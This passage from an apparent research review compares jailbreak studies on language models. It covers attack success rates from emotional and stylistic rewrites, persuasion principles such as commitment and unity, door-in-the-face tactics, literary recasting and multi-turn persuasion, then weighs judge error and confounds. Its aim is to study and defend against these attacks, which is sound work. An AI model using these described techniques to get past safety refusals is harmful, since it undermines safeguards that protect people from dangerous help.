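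| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.5% | 25.5% | 5.5% | 28.2% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0% | 28.0% | 11.5% | 17.3% | 30.1% |
| Grok 4 | 14.0% | 28.5% | 5.5% | 39.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.5% | 34.0% | 13.0% | 37.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 39.0% | 9.5% | 23.1% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.5% | 45.5% | 13.0% | 41.0% | 64.1% |
| Command R+ | 25.5% | 55.5% | 26.0% | 29.5% | 59.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 26.5% | 57.5% | 14.0% | 21.8% | 75.6% |
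| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.5% | 63.0% | 14.0% | 35.9% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.0% | 64.5% | 21.0% | 53.2% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 35.5% | 74.0% | 33.0% | 74.4% | 72.4% |

The headline rise of 57 points comes from Llama-3.2-3B, which went from 7.0% to 64.5%. Within this one experiment, models that did well on the plain HarmBench requests also tended to do well on the rewrites ($\rho \approx 0.76$). The models' ranking on the rewrites was similar between HarmBench and MultiJail (0.84) and between HarmBench and JailbreakHub (0.78).

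The size of the rise was less consistent. Model rankings by percentage-point increase agree well between HarmBench and MultiJail (0.81), but very little between either of them and JailbreakHub (0.31 and 0.25). In the most extreme case, rewriting raised Grok 4's ASR by 29.5 points on MultiJail but by only 0.6 on JailbreakHub. So even with the same styles and judge, changing the requests can make a vulnerable model appear resistant.

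Panda and Rai's Qwen2.5 results don't support the description of the weakness as "scaling-resistant" in their abstract. On the HarmBench rewrites, ASR fell from 74.0% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 7.0% for the largest, though not at every step. But the rewrites multiplied the odds of failure by about as much for the largest model (4.9) as for the smallest (5.2); the largest just started from a much lower rate. Its odds ratio is a rough estimate, because it failed on only three plain requests. In the Llama family, the 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 3-billion one, and much worse than the 1-billion one.

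### What a single style does

Fearful, curious and compassionate rewrites worked best, with success rates between 12% and 14% on HarmBench and just under 7% on MultiJail. These results are modest compared with those for the plain requests. If the figures by style and by model were counted the same way, a single fearful rewrite raised HarmBench success from 10.4% to 13.2%, and eight of the eleven styles lowered it. On JailbreakHub, the plain requests succeeded 32.1% of the time, while no style exceeded 12.8%.

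Style changed which requests succeeded more than how many. In plain form, 10.4% of requests worked, compared with 13.2% in fearful form, but only 3.5% worked in both. The other 9.7% that worked in fearful form had failed in plain form, and about two thirds of the requests that had worked in plain form failed in fearful form. This would explain why eleven styles together succeed so much more often than any one of them. It also makes it hard to describe a model as weak against fear in general, because the outcome depends so much on the particular request.

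Neutralising the prompts with GPT-4.1 reduced the average HarmBench ASR from 36.1% to 11.0%, close to the plain rate. Panda and Rai take this as causal evidence that style explains much of the effect. The HarmBench result fits that reading, but on JailbreakHub the same step cut ASR from 48.7% to 5.7%, far below the rate for the plain originals. GPT-4.1 must have removed something besides the added style from the JailbreakHub prompts, perhaps jailbreak wording already in the originals.

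Neutral wording doesn't always make responses safer. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B gave harmful help more often when it restated distressed users' requests neutrally. Panda and Rai tested only harmful requests, so it is unclear how their defence would affect a frightened person asking an ordinary question.

### Persuasion old and new

The best-known early study of persuasion is *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024), in which Zeng, Lin and colleagues trained a model to rewrite harmful requests using forty persuasion techniques. The rewritten requests had success rates of up to 92%. Newer models differ in how well they resist this attack. *The Trojan Knowledge* (2025) reports that five versions of it performed poorly against strongly guarded commercial models, but similar logical appeals succeeded about 59% of the time on the two Qwen3.5 models in *PsychoSafe*.

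Meincke and colleagues ran a much more controlled test on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked the models for help making six regulated substances, chosen so that the models neither always refused nor always complied. For each of seven persuasion principles, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a matched control, and they ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones, an odds ratio of about 1.9.

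| Principle | What the persuasive version adds | Control | Persuasion | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment | An easier, related request comes first | 47% | 83% | 5.5 |
| Unity | The request comes from a family member | 23% | 45% | 2.7 |
| Social proof | Other people commonly do the same | 57% | 76% | 2.4 |
| Authority | The request comes from a famous expert | 25% | 35% | 1.6 |
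| Liking | Praise for the model | 19% | 26% | 1.5 |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% | 1.5 |
| Reciprocity | The user has done the model a favour | 24% | 31% | 1.4 |

Of the principles tested, liking and unity come closest to affection, but their effects were quite different. Meincke and colleagues caution against ranking the principles because the effects depended heavily on the wording of each prompt. They also counted partial answers that left out quantities or temperatures as compliance, so the rates overstate how often a user would have got usable instructions.

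All 21 combinations of model and principle showed a rise, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant, which suggests that three developers' models share a weakness. The published account doesn't give rates for each model, so we can't tell which resists best. The researchers had earlier found a larger effect on GPT-4o mini, from 33.4% to 72.1%, but with easier requests, including one to insult the user.

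Subtlety seems to matter more with newer models, which sometimes identified the flattery in their reasoning. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that compliance drops sharply when a model detects a tactic. For time pressure to work, the researchers had to hide it in a list of dull technical details. A model could therefore seem resistant in one study and vulnerable in another because the second team disguised its pressure better.

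### The same tactic with opposite effects

Jordan (2026) also tested those three models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. The door-in-the-face technique starts with an excessive request, which the other party refuses, and then makes a smaller one. Jordan tried it on nine models with 60 questions that asked for a negative opinion about a type of real institution. The next table shows how often six of the models answered the smaller request.

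| Model | Asked directly | After refusing the larger request | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be chance. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 come from the same developer and answered the direct question equally often, yet the tactic changed their compliance in opposite directions. The tactic had little effect on GPT-5 mini, although the commitment tactic had doubled the same version's compliance in Meincke and colleagues' experiment, from 32.7% to 65.8%. A model that gives way to one form of social pressure evidently doesn't necessarily give way to another.

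Jordan's control conditions help explain the split. On all nine models, retreating from a larger version of the same request worked better than making the request after an unrelated refusal, although the advantage on two of them could be due to chance. The unrelated refusal raised compliance by 16.8 points on Opus 5 and lowered it by 30.5 on Haiku 4.5. The models therefore seem to share some response to the concession but differ in how an earlier refusal affects them.

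The tactic's effect also depended on the type of request. When Jordan used requests that Opus 5 sometimes refused, taken from standard test collections, the tactic lowered its compliance by 13.3 points. Most of the refused requests in those collections were for something usable, such as instructions or code, whereas the 60 questions called only for a judgement. Results from opinion questions may therefore be a poor guide to how models handle requests for dangerous help.

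Some evidence suggests that the same kinds of pressure are strongest across models. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on about ten million multiple-choice clinical decisions under six kinds of pressure. Without a safety reminder, the models chose a harmful option 14.3% of the time under no pressure and 16.0% under an order from a superior, the most effective pressure. Threats and peer pressure had smaller effects.

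The pressures ranked in the same order for invented cases and real hospital records, and Omar and colleagues describe a similar pattern in proprietary, open-source and medical models. But a one-sentence reminder to check or escalate unsafe instructions cut the rate of harmful choices under orders from 16.0% to 9.6%, a far larger change than any pressure produced. The main paper doesn't give rates for individual models, so they could share a sensitivity to authority and still differ greatly in how often they make harmful choices.

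### Whether emotion is special

If unemotional changes of style weaken refusals as much as fear does, a model's response to emotional rewriting may come from a broader weakness. Panda and Rai's experiment suggests this, since curiosity worked as well as fear. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test, using a language model to recast harmful requests as literary and scholarly exercises, such as a theological debate or the interpretation of a bureaucratic text. Across 31 models, the attack success rate rose from 3.84% to 55.75%.

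That is an odds ratio of about 32, compared with about 5 for Panda and Rai's rewrites and 1.67 for the stressful stories. Besides changing the style, the literary rewrites hid the harmful aim inside an analysis task, which could make a model treat the answer as part of a reading exercise. Galisai and colleagues also told their judge models to mark uncertain cases as unsafe, which probably raised the rates.

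The success rates of the five literary forms ranged from 36.8% for a stream-of-consciousness memoir to 64.7% for the theological debate. The memoir worked least well even though it is the most personal of the five and the closest to an emotional appeal, so a rewrite clearly doesn't need to express distress to get past refusals.

Work on poetry suggests why unusual forms succeed as jailbreaks. Qwen3-14B's attention patterns clearly distinguish verse from prose but are poor predictors of which poems will succeed, and no single poetic device accounts for the failures. Several small irregularities may together make a request unlike the wording that safety training covered.

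This supports mismatched generalization as an explanation for why rewritten requests succeed, but the explanation doesn't extend easily to emotional priming, since the relaxation texts in the stress experiment had no detectable effect. An odd context may not be enough when the request keeps its familiar wording, so any effect of priming would have to come from the emotional content.

Evidence from speech also hints that emotion can have an effect of its own, because a speaker can change tone without changing the words. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models under Speaker Emotional Variations* reports that the level of unsafe replies varies with the speaker's emotion. Emotion may therefore matter both as an unfamiliar style and as a signal about the speaker, and a model could handle one well and the other badly.

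### Comparing the same models across studies

Very few models appear in more than one of these experiments. The stress experiment and the literary one share three.

| Model | ASR after stressful stories | Odds ratio for stress | ASR after literary rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.42% | 2.21 | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.65% | 2.17 | 81.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.50% | 1.64 | 54.2% |

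Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful help least often in both, while the other two models switched order. With three models, the same one would come first in two unrelated rankings a third of the time. The odds ratios give a different order, with Grok 4.1 Fast least affected by stress, but their intervals overlap so much that this order means little.

The stress experiment and Panda and Rai's experiment have only one model in common, Llama-3.1-8B, but both include models from seven of the same families. The next table pairs similar models where possible and gives the HarmBench figures for rewriting.

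| Family | After stressful stories | ASR | After rewriting in eleven styles | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi | Phi-4 | 0.15% | Phi-4-mini | 7.0% |
| GPT | GPT-5-mini | 0.27% | GPT-4o mini | 28.0% |
| Mistral | Mistral-Medium-3.1 | 2.27% | Ministral-8B | 57.5% |
| Grok | Grok-4.1-fast | 2.50% | Grok 4 | 28.5% |
| Command | Command-R7B | 3.15% | Command R+ | 55.5% |
| Qwen | Qwen3-8B | 3.77% | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.0% |
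| Llama | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.69% | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% |

The two rankings barely agree ($\rho \approx 0.21$), and ranking by odds ratio instead gives about −0.25. With only seven pairs, chance alone often produces values between −0.75 and 0.75, and six of the pairs match different models, so the data can't rule out that resistance is a moderately stable trait. Llama-3.1-8B, the one exact match, had the highest failure rate of the ten models in the stress experiment but the fifth lowest of the sixteen after rewriting. The Phi models did best under both framings, which may be because they rarely give harmful help however a request is worded.

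The sharpest reversal involves persuasion over several turns. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) had one model play a user who spent five turns pressing another model to write an essay against a scientific or historical consensus. The six topics included creationism, vaccine safety and Holocaust denial. The model playing the user generated its own arguments, such as a claim that other AI systems routinely handle the request.

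| Family | Essays written under persuasion | ASR after literary rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 51% (version 4.7) | 15.6% (version 4.6) |
| Qwen3.5 | 24% (397B) | 29.3% (27B) |
| Grok 4.20 | 11% | 77.2% |

The order is exactly reversed between the two columns, although only Grok 4.20 is the same model in both. The order under persuasion was the same whichever of the three models did the persuading. Each framing seems to produce its own consistent ranking.

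Part of the reversal probably comes from what the experimenters asked for. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote an essay in all 30 conversations about creationism but in none about Holocaust denial. It often would not write an essay without a note saying it was one-sided, but Nogueira and colleagues still counted those essays as failures. Anthropic may have trained its models to treat arguing a contested position as a reasonable request and to be much more cautious about technical help. That would be consistent with the difference Jordan found in Claude Opus 5 between opinion questions and requests from standard test collections.

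## Whether existing models can separate the three causes

Because the models rank differently under different framings, a test of the three causes has to keep the framing fixed and compare models that differ in only one respect. The ten-model stress experiment kept the framing fixed, but its open-weight and proprietary models differ in almost every respect that could matter.

### What else differs between the two groups

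| | Five open-weight models | Five proprietary models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where they ran | The researchers' own graphics card | The providers' services |
| Size | 14 billion parameters or fewer | Undisclosed, probably larger in most cases |
| Service-side safeguards | None | Unknown |
| Release date | July 2024 to April 2025 | August to December 2025 |

If the open-weight models fail more often, any row of the table could be the reason. This is called confounding, and for the first row it is complete. Suppose publishing the weights changes the log odds of harmful help by $b$, and running a model locally changes them by $c$:

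$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\cdot\text{open} + c\cdot\text{local}.$$

Every open-weight model ran locally and no proprietary model did, so the data can determine only the sum $b + c$, and no statistical adjustment can separate $b$ from $c$.

Google is the only developer with a model in each group. But Gemma-3-12B and Gemini-3-flash also differ in size, age and where they ran, so comparing them doesn't isolate a single cause.

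The service used to access a model can change the model's score without changing its weights. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, sent 2,622 attack prompts to 82 models through a single access service. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an attack success rate of zero, but most of its replies were brief content-filter blocks, not refusals with an explanation, so its score doesn't show how the model would respond without the filter.

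### A rank test with ten models

A claim about open-weight models in general needs a test that treats each model as one observation. Kuznetsov and colleagues didn't run one, so the calculations below are new and use their published figures.

The test compares every open-weight model with every proprietary one, which makes 25 pairs. If access made no difference, the open-weight model would have the higher value in about half of them.

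| Measure | Pairs in which the open-weight model is higher | Exact two-sided p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASR without a system prompt | 18 of 25 | 0.31 |
| Odds ratio for stress | 7 of 25 | 0.31 |

The open-weight models tend to fail more often, while stress tends to increase the odds of failure by a larger factor in the proprietary models. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about three times in ten, so neither tendency is good evidence of a general difference between the two groups.

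With five models in each group, there are 25 pairs of one open-weight and one proprietary model, and p falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the same group fails more often in at least 23 of them. Phi-4 had no failures without a system prompt, so the proprietary model failed more often in all five of its pairs. Even if the other four open-weight models had failed more often than every proprietary model, the count would have been 20 and p about 0.15, as happened with ASR under stress.

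It may seem odd that an experiment with 72,800 replies can say so little. More replies give a more exact rate for each model, but they don't show how much other models would vary. For the average of $m$ models with $n$ requests each, the squared standard error is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{m}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{v}{n}\right),$$

where $\tau^2$ is the real variation between models and $v$ is the chance variation in a single reply. Extra requests shrink only the second term.

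Without a system prompt, the open-weight models' average ASR is 1.85 points higher than the proprietary models'. With models as the unit of analysis, the standard error of this gap is about 1.27 points, and even unlimited requests would reduce it only to about 1.22. Treating all 5,200 replies as independent gives a standard error of 0.37 points, a fifth of the gap. That smaller error would suit a claim about these ten models, but the release-policy explanation is about models nobody has tested yet.

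If the tendency truly held in 18 of 25 pairs, a study would need about 54 models, half of each kind, for an 80% chance of detecting it. That is feasible, since Helm and colleagues tested 82. But adding more models of the same kinds would not remove the confounding. If size and access had a correlation of 0.9, separating their effects would take about five times as many models as if they were uncorrelated, because the correlation multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by $1/(1-0.9^2) \approx 5.3$.

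### How judge error could create a gap

These calculations also assume that the judge was right. Judge error matters a great deal here because most of the measured ASRs are between 1% and 3%. Suppose that the true rate of harmful help was 1% after both neutral and stressful text, and that the judge caught 90% of the real cases. The reported rates of 1.58% and 2.61% would still appear if the judge wrongly flagged 0.69% of harmless replies in one condition and 1.73% in the other:

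$$0.9(0.01) + 0.0069(0.99) \approx 0.0158, \qquad 0.9(0.01) + 0.0173(0.99) \approx 0.0261.$$

About ten extra mistakes per thousand replies would therefore account for the whole stress effect. Such mistakes could also explain the gap between open-weight and proprietary models after neutral text, 2.44% against 0.71%. If both groups truly failed 0.5% of the time, false-positive rates of 2.0% and 0.3% would produce that gap.

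Real judges often make more mistakes than this. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels. The HarmBench classifier, which scored the stress experiment, agreed with people on 88.3% of 400 replies. The best of the six judges wrongly flagged 5.8% of harmless replies, and the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged a larger share. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested the same classifier on 596 replies, and its figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 52 of the 326 harmless ones, or 16%.

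Such rates can't apply to the stress experiment, however. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for recovering the true rate $\theta$ from the measured rate $\hat p$, using the share of real successes that the judge catches ($q_1$) and the share of failures that it correctly passes ($q_0$):

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

With Gao's error rates and the measured 1.58%, the formula gives an impossible true rate of about −18%. The classifier flagged only 1.58% of the replies after neutral text, so its false-positive rate on those replies can hardly have been higher than that.

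Most of those replies were presumably plain refusals, which are easy to classify. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) left replies with phrases such as "I'm sorry" out of its test set because most judges classify them easily. Judges make most of their mistakes on replies that neither clearly refuse nor clearly help, so it matters whether some models or contexts produce more of these.

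Some models' replies do seem harder to judge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues collected human labels for 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and people considered only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced selection of replies to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Llama-3.1-8B also had the most recorded failures in the stress experiment. Automated judges were generally slightly less accurate on the smaller models, so judge error could also vary with access among the ten models.

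Stress could also make replies harder to judge, for instance if a model worked details of an ambush into its answer. But the classifier flagged only four of Phi-4's 2,600 replies under stress and seven of GPT-5-mini's, so stressful context doesn't cause false positives in every model. The size of the problem is unknown, but measuring it would take little work. People could read all 843 replies that the classifier flagged after neutral or stressful text, without being told which text came first.

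A judge can distort a comparison of odds ratios even if its error rates are the same for every model. Suppose stress triples the odds of harmful help for two models, whose rates without stress are 0.2% and 6%. If the judge detects 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, the measured odds ratio is about 1.5 for the first model and 2.8 for the second. The first model looks much less sensitive to stress than it is because false positives make up most of its flagged responses.

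Correcting every model's score with the same error rates can make comparisons between models worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judge quality as $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When one judge marked answers to biology questions, $J$ was 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and a shared correction put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. The same arithmetic applies to detecting harm, although this judge was marking exam answers. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each model.

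Replies to emotional prompts are particularly hard for chat models to judge because they may open with an apology or sympathy. When Gao put a refusal sentence in front of otherwise unchanged harmful replies, three small chat models reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts, while the HarmBench classifier reversed 0.4%. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) also found that changing the style of replies could raise the share of harmful ones that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. A larger judge such as GPT-4.1 may do better, but researchers studying emotional prompts need to check this on their own replies.

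### Predicting susceptibility from behaviour

If a model's behaviour reveals how easily it can be jailbroken, it might seem to reveal the cause too. Helm and colleagues have made the prediction work quite well. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how far apart two models were across $m$ prompts:

$$D_{ii'} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\,\lVert \mu_i - \mu_{i'} \rVert,$$

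where $\mu_i$ holds the numbers for model $i$'s replies. These distances place the models on a map, and a new model's position gives an estimate of its ASR from models whose ASR is already known. The best-known version of the method combines this estimate with the new model's own ASR on the same few prompts.

The researchers trained the predictor on 50 of the 79 models with complete data and tested it on the other 29, repeating this over 200 random splits. The task was to pick out the most easily jailbroken quarter. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for guessing. The combined method scored 0.84 with ten prompts and 0.94 with fifty.

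Much of that success comes from measuring the new model's ASR directly. With fifty prompts, the combined method gave that measurement 84% of the weight. The map helped most when there were very few prompts. With five, the map alone scored 0.67, compared with 0.59 for the direct estimate. Harmless prompts produced maps about as useful as those from a typical harmful category, which suggests that the map reflects how a model generally replies.

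The predictor had no information about architecture, alignment training or release policy. Any of the three could affect both how a model replies and its ASR, so we would expect a strong relationship between the two under any of the explanations. Comparing open-weight and proprietary models that are close together on the map wouldn't separate the causes either, because if release policy affects behaviour, matching models on behaviour removes part of the effect the comparison is meant to find.

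In a second experiment, Helm and colleagues gave one small open-weight model, Gemma-3-4B, 100 different system prompts. Its ASR ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%, and the method still identified the most vulnerable quarter with a score of 0.86 from fifty prompts. Architecture, size, alignment training and release policy were the same throughout, so the method can predict susceptibility even when none of the three causes varies.

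The map does provide weak evidence about access. Its best division of the 82 models had three groups, each containing both open-weight and proprietary models. OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini were in the same group as open-weight reasoning models from Nvidia and Alibaba. However, the groups were poorly separated, and the attacks were not specifically emotional.

### Comparisons that would isolate each cause

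| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it | Closest existing test with emotional prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Service-side safeguards | The same weights with and without them | Neutral rewording in front of sixteen models |
| Alignment training | One base model with different alignment training | Three apparent pairs of ordinary and reasoning models |
| Size | One training recipe at several sizes | Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters |
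| Architecture | One training recipe with different layer designs | None |

Panda and Rai supplied the first and third of these tests. On HarmBench, their neutral rewording step cut the average ASR of the fourteen open-weight models from 37% to 11%. The two proprietary models averaged 28% without the step. Rewording therefore lowered the open-weight average by 26 points with no change to the weights, nearly three times the 9-point gap between the two groups. Anyone who hosts a downloaded model can add such a step, so its benefit doesn't depend on keeping the weights private. However, Panda and Rai didn't test the filters that providers actually use.

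Several developers publish a model's weights and also offer the model through their own service. Sending the same emotional prompts to both versions, with the same settings, would show what the service adds. It wouldn't show whether the developer trained the model differently because it planned to publish the weights. Testing that would require training records, or pairs of open-weight and proprietary models from one developer with similar sizes and release dates.

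Among the studies that used emotional requests, Xun and colleagues' comes closest to testing alignment training. They compared ordinary models with what appear to be retrained reasoning versions, but the retraining wasn't designed to change how the models respond to emotion, and its effect differed from pair to pair. The fine-tuning experiments on warmth and style controlled the training much better but didn't test emotional requests for harmful help. Miao and colleagues changed activations but not weights, which can show how emotion acts inside a model but not why two models differ.

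A better experiment would give one base model two versions of alignment training that differ only in whether they include refusals of distressed users. It would then test both resulting models on harmful requests that follow either neutral or stressful text. With AdvBench requests and failure rates like those of Qwen3-8B, the experiment would need about 1,700 replies in each of the four conditions for an 80% chance of detecting that the extra training had removed the stress effect entirely. With requests that the model already answers about a third of the time, about 110 replies per condition would be enough, and judge error would matter less. These figures are for independent replies, so the experiment would need more replies if it used repeated or similar requests.

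The Qwen2.5 series is a reasonable test of size, but Alibaba may not have trained every model in it the same way. Researchers could fill the table's gap on architecture by repeating *PsychoSafe*'s comparison of a dense and a mixture-of-experts model, using the stressful stories or the fearful rewrites.

Each of these experiments should also train every version several times, since even models trained with the same recipe can break on different jailbreaks.
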